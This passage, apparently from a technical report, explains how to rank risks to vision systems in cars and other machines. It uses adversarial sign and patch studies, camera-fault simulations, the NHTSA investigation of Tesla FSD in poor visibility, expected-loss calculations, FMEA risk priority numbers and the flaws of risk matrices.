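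Suppose a car has ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each chance will hide it throughout only 35% of approaches (0.9^10). A fake sign that the car accepts just 10% of the time at each chance will fool it at least once on 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9^10). Successive video frames are similar, so the chances are not independent and the true gap would be smaller, but a team that tests single images could still easily rank the two attacks in the wrong order. When Wang and colleagues allowed for the car's memory of signs, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90%, roughly, to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

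Memory for signs can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that failed to recognise the altered stop signs had it. The study therefore gives a team no good reason to assume that its product is safe because it remembers signs. It supports testing the whole product and including fake signs in the tests, since the tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs.

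### What real attackers do

Researchers ran all these tests. There is much less evidence about people who want to cause harm, and a good deal of it comes from outside computer vision. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from universities and industry, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to the input would most increase a model's error, and many laboratory attacks depend on it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites that finding.

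Both studies concern systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Outsiders can't normally query such a system or see its gradients, and changing one feature of network traffic often forces changes in others. These obstacles are weaker for a camera, because its owner can test it as often as they like and anyone can put an object in front of it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) says that security practitioners give these attacks low priority because real adversaries use simpler methods. Practitioners' current priorities don't show that those simpler methods will remain available. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics fooled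 a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. The number of entries in the catalogue is therefore a poor estimate of the threat.

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence that nobody is trying to attack these systems. If a car misses a stop sign because of a sticker, the report may record only that the car missed the sign. To discover the cause, investigators would need the camera footage, and somebody would have to suspect an attack.

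Face recognition gives attackers a clearer motive, because a successful impostor may get into a building or a bank account. He might try a photograph or a mask, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The operator can also measure the threat more easily than a carmaker can, since each attempt happens at a known door or login. Staff can estimate how often people try to cheat by reviewing a random sample of both accepted and rejected attempts, since reviewing only the rejected ones would miss every impostor who got in.

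### Should attacks rank low or high?

The case for a low rank is that attackers have easier options. Somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can remove the sign, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and affects every make of car. Under Breier and Hou's rule, an easier method makes a harder one irrelevant when it causes at least the same harm and needs no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment. If the manufacturer can block the easier method, it should do that first and then reconsider the harder one. If it can't, the harder method adds no risk of that harm.

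The rule holds only if both attacks cause the same harm. A missing stop sign may also confuse human drivers, so somebody may report it within hours, while a sticker that affects only automated cars could stay up for weeks. The team then needs to rate the sticker separately, even though an attacker could remove the sign instead.

One argument for ranking attacks highly is that a single successful method may work on every copy of a product. A scratched lens affects one car, while a printed pattern that defeats its vision model may affect every car running the same software. Designing the pattern is difficult, but once one attacker has done it, others need only print it. Eight of the ten published hardware attacks that Breier and Hou examined either exposed something shared by many units or defeated a check that other protections depended on.

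The results from Wang and colleagues limit this argument but don't refute it. Their attacks did not spread from one make of car to another, so a single poster looks unlikely to defeat most cars on the road for now. But both successful attacks worked on every run against the same function, and other cars of that model with the same software would presumably have the same weakness. A firm with a large fleet of one model has more reason to worry than a city with many makes of car.

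For most teams, it makes sense to rank elaborate digital attacks low unless outsiders can reach the image stream, and to test cheap printed objects on the complete system even if nobody has reported an attack. Breier and Hou would reassess a rating when the design changes, a new type of attacker becomes relevant, or someone publishes an attack on a similar component. A vision team should also reassess its ranking after strengthening a defence, because attackers may then switch to a method the team had ranked low.

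## What happens in operation when the vision system fails?

Most of a vision system's wrong outputs hurt nobody. To find the ones that do, a team has to trace the effects of each error until either an accident happens or something prevents it.

The consequences of a missed detection depend first on what the detector missed and where it was. If a car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h with low sun shining into its camera misses a pedestrian 80 metres away, it still has several seconds to detect her, but at 10 metres even immediate full braking would not stop the car before it reached her.

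How long a miss lasts also matters. Many systems have a tracker, software that carries an object's position forward for a few frames when the detector loses it. Suppose sensor noise and low sun each make the detector miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames. Noise scatters the misses at random, so any given run of five frames has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being all misses, and the tracker can fill the gaps. Low sun makes the detector miss the pedestrian in every frame of one approach in ten. The two conditions get the same score if frames are counted separately, though low sun is far more likely to lead to a collision.

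The outcome depends on whether anything detects the problem and who can still act. A car might detect that its camera image is washed out and slow down, or the driver might see a pedestrian the system missed. A fallback is anything that limits the harm when vision fails, such as a warning, a second sensor, a human or a safe stop. A warning works only if the system detects its own failure, but a radar that runs all the time may detect the pedestrian either way.

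### Severity and controllability

Besides its exposure classes, ISO 26262 has two ratings for this chain of events. Severity describes the injuries an accident would cause, and controllability is how likely the driver, or someone else in danger, is to prevent them.

| Level | Severity | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0: no injuries | C0: controllable in general |
| 1 | S1: light to moderate injuries | C1: at least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
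| 2 | S2: severe or life-threatening injuries, survival probable | C2: at least 90% could avoid it |
| 3 | S3: life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | C3: fewer than 90% could avoid it |

Analysts combine the severity and controllability classes with the exposure class to get a safety level. The same miss can fall into different severity classes. Failing to detect a pedestrian at 50 km/h is clearly S3, while at walking pace in a car park it might be S1.

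Controllability depends heavily on time. Suppose a car with driver assistance is travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, when its vision system stops detecting a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 52 metres. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car covers another 62.5 metres. That leaves about 35 metres, or 1.4 seconds, for the system to detect the problem and warn the driver. If the warning comes after 3 seconds, the car hits the lorry at about 78 km/h.

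The image is equally bad in both cases, and the driver reacts equally fast, so an analyst can't reliably rate controllability without knowing when the warning comes. The analyst also has to estimate how attentive a driver will be after an hour of watching the car steer itself. C3 is the safer assumption for an unsupervised delivery robot, because only passers-by can act.

### Scoring errors by what the system does next

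Nobody can trace the consequences of thousands of test errors by hand, so researchers have built parts of the chain from error to consequence into the score. Some metrics weight a missed object by distance or speed, like the safety metric that gave a street scene a score of zero because of one missed cyclist. Others compare what the car would do next with and without the error.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, twice on each scene. The first run uses the true objects and the second uses the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for every place the car might go. If p is a place's probability in the first run and q is its probability in the second, the score adds up the following over all places:

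p × ln(p / q)

In a simplified case with two actions, braking or not braking, a planner brakes with probability 0.95 when the detector finds a pedestrian. If the detector misses her, the probability falls to 0.10, and the score is 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.90), or about 2.0. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle might lower the probability of braking only from 0.95 to 0.94, which gives a score of about 0.001.

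In scenes where this measure and standard detection scores disagreed, human judges agreed with this measure 79% of the time. But it measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is, so passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right may score as badly as driving into it.

A later test was less favourable to planner-based measures. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran 16 detectors in a complete simulated driving system and checked which scores predicted how well the car drove. A score that combines average precision with errors in properties such as position, size and speed was a better predictor than average precision alone. They advised against relying only on planner-based measures. A team can reasonably report such a measure beside the performance drop, but it should also test how well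 the full system drives in the conditions near the top of its list.

### Camera faults in six detectors and a simulated car

Secci and Ceccarelli (2020), in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, started with the camera itself. They carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, the component-by-component method described earlier, on five parts of a car's camera:

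- the lens
- the camera body
- the Bayer filter, a mosaic of tiny coloured filters that lets the sensor record colour
- the image sensor
- the processor that turns the sensor's signal into a finished picture

Secci and Ceccarelli found 26 types of failure, including condensation, dead pixels and damage to the sensor from another vehicle's laser scanner. An analyst would normally then rank these by risk, using the probability and severity of each. Secci and Ceccarelli lacked the data to give credible ratings, so they simulated the failures instead.

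An extended version of the study applied 130 failure settings, including 25 strengths of blur and 36 patterns of dirt, to street images from the KITTI dataset. It then tested six car detectors on these images, four using one camera and two using a pair. The detectors were scored by average precision, and a detection counted as a match if its IoU was at least 0.7.

With most kinds of dirt and scratches, most of the detectors scored within 5% of their results on clean images. The effect of rain ranged from harmless to severe, depending on factors such as the number and size of the drops. Lens flare lowered the scores of single-camera detectors by 27 to 32 points, but those of two-camera detectors by at most 13, probably because the flare often covered only a small part of the image and the second camera could partly compensate. A second camera did not help with large changes in brightness,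 because two-camera detectors need both images to be good.

Colour faults did more damage than a person would expect. Chromatic aberration is a lens defect that leaves coloured fringes around objects, and the camera's processor normally corrects it. At the stronger of two settings, uncorrected aberration lowered the FastBox detector's score from 87% to 7% and the SqueezeDet+ detector's from 89% to 30%. When a simulated Bayer filter failure turned the picture grey, all four single-camera detectors scored below 10%.

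The driving tests used Carla, a driving simulator, and an existing agent that plans its path from one front camera and the car's speed. Secci and Ceccarelli chose 17 of the failure settings and ran 150 drives with each, plus 150 with clean images, for a total of 2,700. A drive ended when the car reached its destination, hit something or ran out of time.

| Fault | Six detectors | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
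| Clean images | 81 to 90% or so, for most | 4 collisions in 150 drives |
| Banding (faint stripes) | At most 4 points lost | 6 collisions |
| Scratched or broken lens | Mostly within 5% of the clean score | Among the five worst |
| Strong blur | None above 60% | Among the five worst |
| Uncorrected chromatic aberration | 7 to 68% | Not among the five worst |
| Failed Bayer filter | Four below 10% | Not among the five worst |

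The other three of the worst five were a black image, strong noise and condensation. Banding is mild and blur is serious in both the detection scores and the driving results, but the two measures differ on scratches and colour. A team that used only the detection scores would rank the failed colour filter near the top and the scratched lens near the bottom. In the original version of the study, the agent with grey images collided in at most about 4% of drives in wet weather, close to its rate with clean images.

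However, the driving agent was a different model from the six detectors. Its developers had trained it on images with altered colours, which may explain why grey images barely affected it. It also worked with much smaller images, and the drives used only one of the 16 scratch patterns, which may have been one of the more harmful ones. The comparison is therefore a reason to test the whole system, but it can't show how many collisions a given drop in a detector's score will cause. A team could find out by running both tests on the same model.

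The harm a fault caused in these drives also depended on the surroundings. With a completely black image, the car still finished some of the straight routes, because it kept driving ahead and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened on turns. In the original version, one pattern of ice caused collisions in 3 of 51 sunny drives but 22 of 99 wet ones, so the same camera fault can need a different rank in different weather.

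In some drives, the car stopped for another vehicle and never moved again. Secci and Ceccarelli counted this as a safe failure, which is fair on a quiet simulated street but would be optimistic on a motorway. These stops are one reason the ranking by completed drives differed from the ranking by collisions.

The detectors are now old, so their scores are of historical interest. Newer robot tests by Chen and colleagues (2026) also judge camera faults by whether the machine completes its task. The tested models turn images directly into movements, so they have no separate detection score to compare.

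### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

Simulated drives without a human don't test whether a driver would have stepped in. Some evidence on this comes from an investigation by the US regulator NHTSA into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

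NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. A 2026 NHTSA document with the same title reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

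Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA believes that crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes either, because they don't know how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust.

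Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene if needed, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail in March 2026. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes an earlier post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that vision had become so good that radar was making the combined signal worse. The company also points to its overall crash figures. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, about 2.4 to 2.7 times the figure of about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features.

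You can't tell from an overall crash rate whether a driving system copes with glare. Suppose human drivers crash at the same rate in all conditions, and the system crashes at 0.3 times that rate in good visibility but ten times that rate in the 1% of miles with poor visibility. Its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.4 times the human rate, even though a quarter of its crashes happen in that 1% of miles.

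In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA is looking at six more incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were limiting FSD. The agency asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it, the alert and the system disengaging. In the lorry example, these intervals determined whether the driver could stop.

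NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" match what the system can do. A driver who believes that statement has less reason to watch the road in fog, so the statement could affect controllability as much as the alert does. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The July letter refers to an "alleged defect", so these documents set out the agency's concerns and are not a finding against Tesla. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla's head of AI promised earlier hazard prediction and faster reactions in the next major version.

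### Why an unnoticed failure ranks higher

If two conditions cause the same number of equally serious misses, the one that the system fails to notice should rank higher, because nothing triggers the fallback. A simple formula gives the size of the difference:

dangerous failures = failures × (1 − chance of noticing in time × chance that the fallback then works)

Suppose fog and low sun reduce performance equally, each causing 20 misses a year. Fog affects the whole image, and the system detects it in time in 90% of those cases. Low sun may hide only the patch of road where the pedestrian is standing, and the system detects it in time in only 20%. If a timely warning works 95% of the time, fog leaves 2.9 dangerous failures a year and low sun leaves 16.2.

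The formula can also change the order of the camera faults. A black image was among the worst faults in the simulated drives, but Secci and Ceccarelli note that software can easily detect it. If a car detects a black image and stops safely, that fault could move well down the list. A scratched lens is harder to detect and may stay in use for months. For each failure in a test, the team should therefore record whether the system raised an alarm and how many seconds were left.

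A fallback helps less when it fails for the same reason as the camera. Fog that blinds the camera also makes it harder for the driver to see, but affects radar much less. Drivers who get many false alarms may also start to ignore alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs those changes involved.

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Nurses at clinics in Thailand took the photographs, often in poor light. The system refused to grade low-quality photographs, and it rejected 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. The fallback was to refer the patient to a specialist, which could mean another journey and time off work.

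Rejecting a photograph inconveniences the patient, but overlooking damage is worse because the patient goes home reassured, perhaps for a year. Suppose 100 patients have blurred photographs and ten of them have the disease. If the system grades every photograph and misses eight of the ten cases, eight patients go untreated. If it rejects all 100 photographs and the patients are referred to a specialist, but four of the ten with the disease never go, those four go untreated and 90 healthy people are referred unnecessarily.

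## How are drop, likelihood and consequence combined into a ranking?

A condition's expected loss is its performance drop multiplied by its likelihood and its consequence. In *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) give a general way to calculate it. Several of them work at Volkswagen, and their main motivation is choosing a vision system for a self-driving car.

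They borrow a definition from statistical decision theory, where the risk of a decision rule is the average loss it causes. A loss is a number for the damage that follows from one output. The tester takes an image, applies a perturbation (any change to the image, from fog to an attack), runs the model and records the loss. The risk is the average over all the images the system might meet and all the perturbations they might undergo, each weighted by its probability. On paper this is a double integral. In practice the tester draws n images and m perturbations at random and computes:

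risk ≈ (sum of the losses over all n × m combinations) / (n × m)

Random draws include few examples of rare conditions. If fog is present 1% of the time, only about 100 of 10,000 draws will be foggy. Schwerdtner and colleagues therefore break the average loss down into scenarios, such as city streets in rain. The tester estimates the average loss r for each scenario, using as many images as necessary. The tester then multiplies each r by a weight w, the scenario's share of real use, and adds up the products.

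Zhao and colleagues sum over cells in the same way, but they count every misclassification equally. Here, a pedestrian missed on the road can carry a larger loss than one missed on the pavement. Each product w × r is one scenario's contribution to the total, so a planner can rank the scenarios by it.

Running the model is the slow part, so the team stores the losses in a table, with an entry for each loss function, image, type of perturbation and random sample of that type. If the system moves to a foggier site, the team changes the weights and adds up the stored losses again. To add a condition, it runs the model on that condition alone. A team that might change its mind about which errors are serious should also save the model's outputs, because it can't recover them from the losses. Retraining the model makes the table obsolete.

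### The 20-model case study

Schwerdtner and colleagues tried the method on 20 versions of the image classifier ResNet, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The networks had 72 or 114 layers and differed in how they were trained. The tests covered changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotation, random noise, simulated rain and fog, and three kinds of adversarial attack. Adding noisy or altered images to the training data improved robustness to random noise about as much as robustness to attacks. A different training objective, guided complement entropy, made the networks much more robust to attacks but had little effect on the other results.

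The value of that second change depends on how likely attacks are, but the study took a plain average of the results instead of weighting them realistically. This treats attacks as if they were as common as rain. An operator whose cameras face no attackers would gain almost nothing from the new objective, even though it improves the average. The loss was also crude. It was 1 if the predicted class changed and 0 if it didn't, so mistaking a car for a truck counted as much as mistaking it for a frog.

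Schwerdtner and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to create meaningful losses and realistic distributions for each application. Their study shows that the calculation is practical, but not that it produces a good ranking. They also suggest giving an attack a fixed probability, such as 0.1%, which ignores how attackers respond to defences.

### A site vehicle that stops for people

Suppose a vehicle on a building site uses a camera to stop for people. For each condition, the team calculates the expected loss per 1,000 encounters with a person:

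expected loss = 1,000 × exposure × added miss rate × (1 − share caught) × severity weight

The added miss rate is the performance drop, in percentage points. The share caught is the proportion of those extra misses where a fallback, such as radar, prevents harm. The severity weight is 1 by day and 2 at night, when the vehicle drives faster. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Exposure | Added miss rate | Caught by fallback | Severity weight | Expected loss |
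|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night noise | 30% | 2 points | 0% | 2 | 12.0 |
| Glare | 4% | 20 points | 10% | 1 | 7.2 |
| Dirty lens | 10% | 3 points | 20% | 1 | 2.4 |
| Fog | 1% | 40 points | 60% | 1 | 1.6 |

For example, 40 of the 1,000 encounters happen in glare. The camera misses an extra 8 people in those encounters, and the fallback prevents harm in 0.8 of these cases on average, which leaves a loss of 7.2. The losses are not accident counts, since many people will step out of the way.

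Night noise has the smallest drop but the largest expected loss, because it is common, the fallback never helps and the vehicle travels faster at night. Fog, despite having the largest drop, has the smallest expected loss. This ranking applies only to one site over one period. If fog were present in 10% of encounters in November and nothing else changed, its expected loss would be 16.0 and it would rank first. Conditions can also coincide, and if glare on a dirty lens does more damage than expected from the two separate figures, the combination needs its own row.

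An adversarial patch, in this example a printed pattern that stops the detector from recognising people, is harder to rank because the team doesn't know its exposure. The team can still calculate the exposure that each rank would require. Suppose the patch adds 80 percentage points to the miss rate, the fallback never helps and the severity weight is 1. The patch would then rank last if it were present in fewer than 0.2% of encounters, and first if it were present in more than 1.5%. Since 1.5% is more often than the site has fog, the team may be able to rule out first place without a precise estimate. It should check again whenever it changes its defences.

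### Which places are secure?

A place in the ranking is secure if plausible errors in the inputs would not change it. The simplest test is to work out how far one input must move before two conditions swap places:

- Night noise falls behind glare if its added miss rate is below 1.2 points, or if its severity weight is below 1.2.
- Fog overtakes a dirty lens if its exposure is above 1.5%, or if the fallback catches fewer than 40% of the misses.
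- Glare falls behind a dirty lens only if its loss is less than a third of the estimate.

Night noise's first place is uncertain because it depends on measuring a small drop accurately. Suppose the team tests 500 images with and without night noise. The noise makes the detector miss 3% of people it had found and find 1% it had missed. The drop is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The expected loss could be anywhere from 1.5 to 22.5, so night noise could rank anywhere from first to last. An error of one point in the measured drop changes the expected loss from night noise by 6.0, but the expected loss from fog by only 0.04.

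The team can also vary all the inputs together. If every loss might be half or double its estimate, night noise still ranks above both a dirty lens and fog, and glare still ranks above fog. The other three pairs could reverse, but night noise would still be first or second, and fog third or fourth.

The team can estimate how likely a reversal is by drawing thousands of random values from each range. Suppose those factors of two are 95% ranges, the errors are independent, and the logarithm of each loss follows a bell curve. Night noise then ranks above glare in about 85% of draws, and a dirty lens ranks above fog in about 79%.

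### Risk priority numbers

Many teams lack the data for such a calculation and use ratings instead. In a traditional failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where 10 means most severe, most frequent or hardest to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000.

The problem is that the ratings put levels in order but don't show how far apart they are. Suppose each step on the occurrence scale means that a failure is ten times as frequent. Moving from 2 to 3 raises the RPN by 50%, while moving from 8 to 9 raises it by only 12.5%.

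Very different failures can also get the same RPN. *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018) notes that 24 combinations of ratings give an RPN of 120. Barsalou (2022) compares two of them in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. One failure could kill somebody but is easy to detect (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). The other has an effect that is almost unnoticeable to customers, but it is very hard to detect (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10).

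In 2019, the American industry group AIAG and the German carmakers' association VDA replaced the RPN in their joint FMEA handbook. *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019), a presentation by an AIAG director, explains that the RPN weights the three factors equally and can't distinguish between combinations that produce the same number. The new method, Action Priority, uses a table of all 1,000 combinations and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. It gives the life-threatening failure in Barsalou's example a high priority and the minor one a low priority. If a failure gets a high priority, the team must act or write down a strong reason why its current measures are enough.

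Action Priority has only three grades, and it ranks the need for action rather than the size of the risk. It also may not save much work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that acting on every high or medium priority required about as many actions as acting on every risk priority number of at least 100. Acting only on high priorities required fewer actions.

A vision team can also misread the term "detection". In an ordinary FMEA, it refers mainly to finding a fault during design or production, not to a vehicle detecting fog while driving. The handbook's supplement on monitoring and system response, which has separate ratings for frequency and monitoring, is closer to what the team needs.

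Suppose the building-site team calculates RPNs, rating severity 10 for night noise and 9 for the other conditions. It rates occurrence 6 for all four, because each adds a miss in 0.3 to 0.8% of encounters. Its detection rating is 10 times the share of misses that the fallback doesn't catch. The RPNs are 600 for night noise, 486 for glare, 432 for a dirty lens and 216 for fog. The order is the same as before, but a dirty lens now looks nearly as bad as glare. Its expected loss is only a third as large. A cutoff of 100 would put all four on the list for action.

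### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a grid with classes of likelihood along one side and classes of harm along the other. Each cell has a rating, often green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher.

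Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox in which one leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. The first leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. In the matrix from a US military safety standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency class, but the first is rated medium because each release counts as negligible harm, while the second is rated high.

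Cox proved that no choice of colours can rule out such reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof, which defines risk as likelihood times harm, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more harmful event must be less likely to pose the same risk. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so they can't follow this curve. If two neighbouring cells have different ratings, the curve through the middle of their shared edge cuts across both. Part of the lower-rated cell is above the curve, where risks are larger, and part of the higher-rated cell is below it.

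For example, suppose two cells both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. One covers harm from 0.4 to 0.6 and is rated medium, while the other covers harm from 0.6 to 0.8 and is rated high. An event with a likelihood and harm of 0.58 has a risk (likelihood times harm) of 0.34 and is rated medium. An event with a likelihood of 0.42 and a harm of 0.62 has a lower risk, 0.26, but is rated high. Smaller cells reduce the size of these possible errors but do not eliminate them.

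Cox then asked what a matrix could still guarantee. He required every red risk to be larger than every green one and did not allow a small increase in likelihood and harm to turn green directly into red. He also required equal risks to have the same colour, as far as a grid allows. With three colours and a three-by-three grid, only one pattern meets these requirements. The lowest row and column are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and harm is red, and the rest are yellow.

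Even this matrix can rate a larger risk green and a smaller one yellow. If each scale has three equal classes, an event with a harm of 0.99 and a likelihood of 0.32 is green, with a risk of about 0.32. An event that scores 0.35 on both scales is yellow, with a risk of about 0.12.

The proof doesn't show how often a given list will contain such errors. But Cox warns that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Many vision conditions follow this pattern. Light rain, for example, is common and usually harmless, while dense fog is rare and dangerous.

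### The tables in the car standards

ISO 26262 converts its ratings for severity, exposure and controllability into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which determines how strict the development process must be. Krisper shows that using the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest level. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management.

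Adding the class numbers makes more sense here than multiplying scores does for an RPN. The exposure classes rise in roughly tenfold steps, and so does the share of people in each controllability class who couldn't avoid the harm. These class numbers therefore behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. The severity classes aren't spaced this regularly.

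Suppose the building-site team uses this table and rates exposure to each condition. It assigns severity S3 to all four conditions, because any of them could lead to a death. It also assigns controllability C3 to all four, because the fallback, treated as the only protection, prevents harm in fewer than 90% of misses. Night noise is in exposure class E4 and gets ASIL D. Glare, fog and a dirty lens are in E3 and get ASIL C, although the expected loss from glare is 4.5 times that from fog. The added miss rate does not affect the ASIL, because the ratings describe what happens once the system has failed.

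The result can also depend on how the team defines exposure. Glare lasts for 4% of encounters, which puts it in E3. But if it occurs briefly on almost every trip, its frequency puts it in E4, which raises its level from C to D. Krisper says that lowering a borderline case from D to C could halve the development effort, so a team has an incentive to choose the definition that gives the lower level.

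For attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 combines the feasibility rating with a rating for impact. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example matrix, in which 5 is the highest risk:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
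| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Breier and Hou explain that if an attacker could carry out a threat in several ways, the standard's example uses the feasibility of the easiest one. A threat with one medium-feasibility way to attack therefore gets the same rating as a threat with ten, although ten give the attacker more chances to succeed. The method for rating feasibility can also change the result. Marques and colleagues rated feasibility differently and gave a Bluetooth attack a risk value of 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example.

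### One workflow for accidents and attacks

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine the two standards in one workflow for camera-based driving. They start from five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy computing needs, decisions that are hard to explain, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. For each weakness, they list accidental hazards and assign ASILs, then list threats and rate their impact and feasibility.

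This approach lets a team see when one weakness causes both safety and security problems. In the analysis, implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, have a relatively low safety impact but pose a higher security risk, because an attacker could provoke them on purpose.

Of the nine threat scenarios, five have a "High" risk level, three "Medium" and one "Low". The five high-risk scenarios are:

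- an unfamiliar object that makes the model fail
- a shift in the data that leads to missed detections
- an object designed to disturb the camera image
- manipulated images in the training data
- a sticker that makes the network interpret a vehicle as empty road

A team with time to deal with only one of these can't tell from the risk level which to choose. The feasibility ratings help a little, since manipulating the training data is rated high and the other four are rated medium. If all five had a severe impact, the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix would give manipulated training data a 5 and the others a 4. But the ratings don't all measure the same thing. The unfamiliar object and the data shift are rated medium because of "rare input", which describes how often something occurs, not how much effort an attack takes.

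Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, without incident data or validation by several experts. Their table is good enough for identifying areas that deserve closer study, which was their aim. The workflow doesn't rank accidents and attacks together because it has no method for converting an ASIL into an attack risk level. Expected loss provides a common scale only if the team can estimate how often people will attempt the attack.

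### When coarse ratings are good enough

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, defends risk matrices because they give quick results in a workshop and start a useful discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* acknowledges the argument that coarse rankings are simpler, more transparent and need less data, so people are more likely to use them in a crisis. It still advises against relying on them, because they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one and hide differences of several orders of magnitude.

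A more careful defence of RPNs comes from radiotherapy. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) used RPNs to compare ways of checking proton-therapy plans before treatment. Experts scored 44 possible failures, first without checks and then with each type of check. Checks based on machine log files lowered the total risk score by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

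Emert and colleagues discuss the problems with multiplying ratings and warn that the percentages are not calibrated estimates of clinical risk, so a 40.3% lower score doesn't mean 40.3% less harm. They value the method because others can see how the experts reached each comparison. They also used the scores to find what each check does best, and they recommend combining the checks instead of choosing the one with the largest reduction.

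Ratings can also be used to filter threats when there are too many to estimate one by one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, built a program that uses language models to work out how someone might attack a car's components. It rates each threat from 1 to 5 and has produced over 8,200 attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take. Penetration tests confirmed 11 critical attack paths that the program found in four projects. This is evidence that the program can find real attacks, but not that its ratings put threats in the right order.

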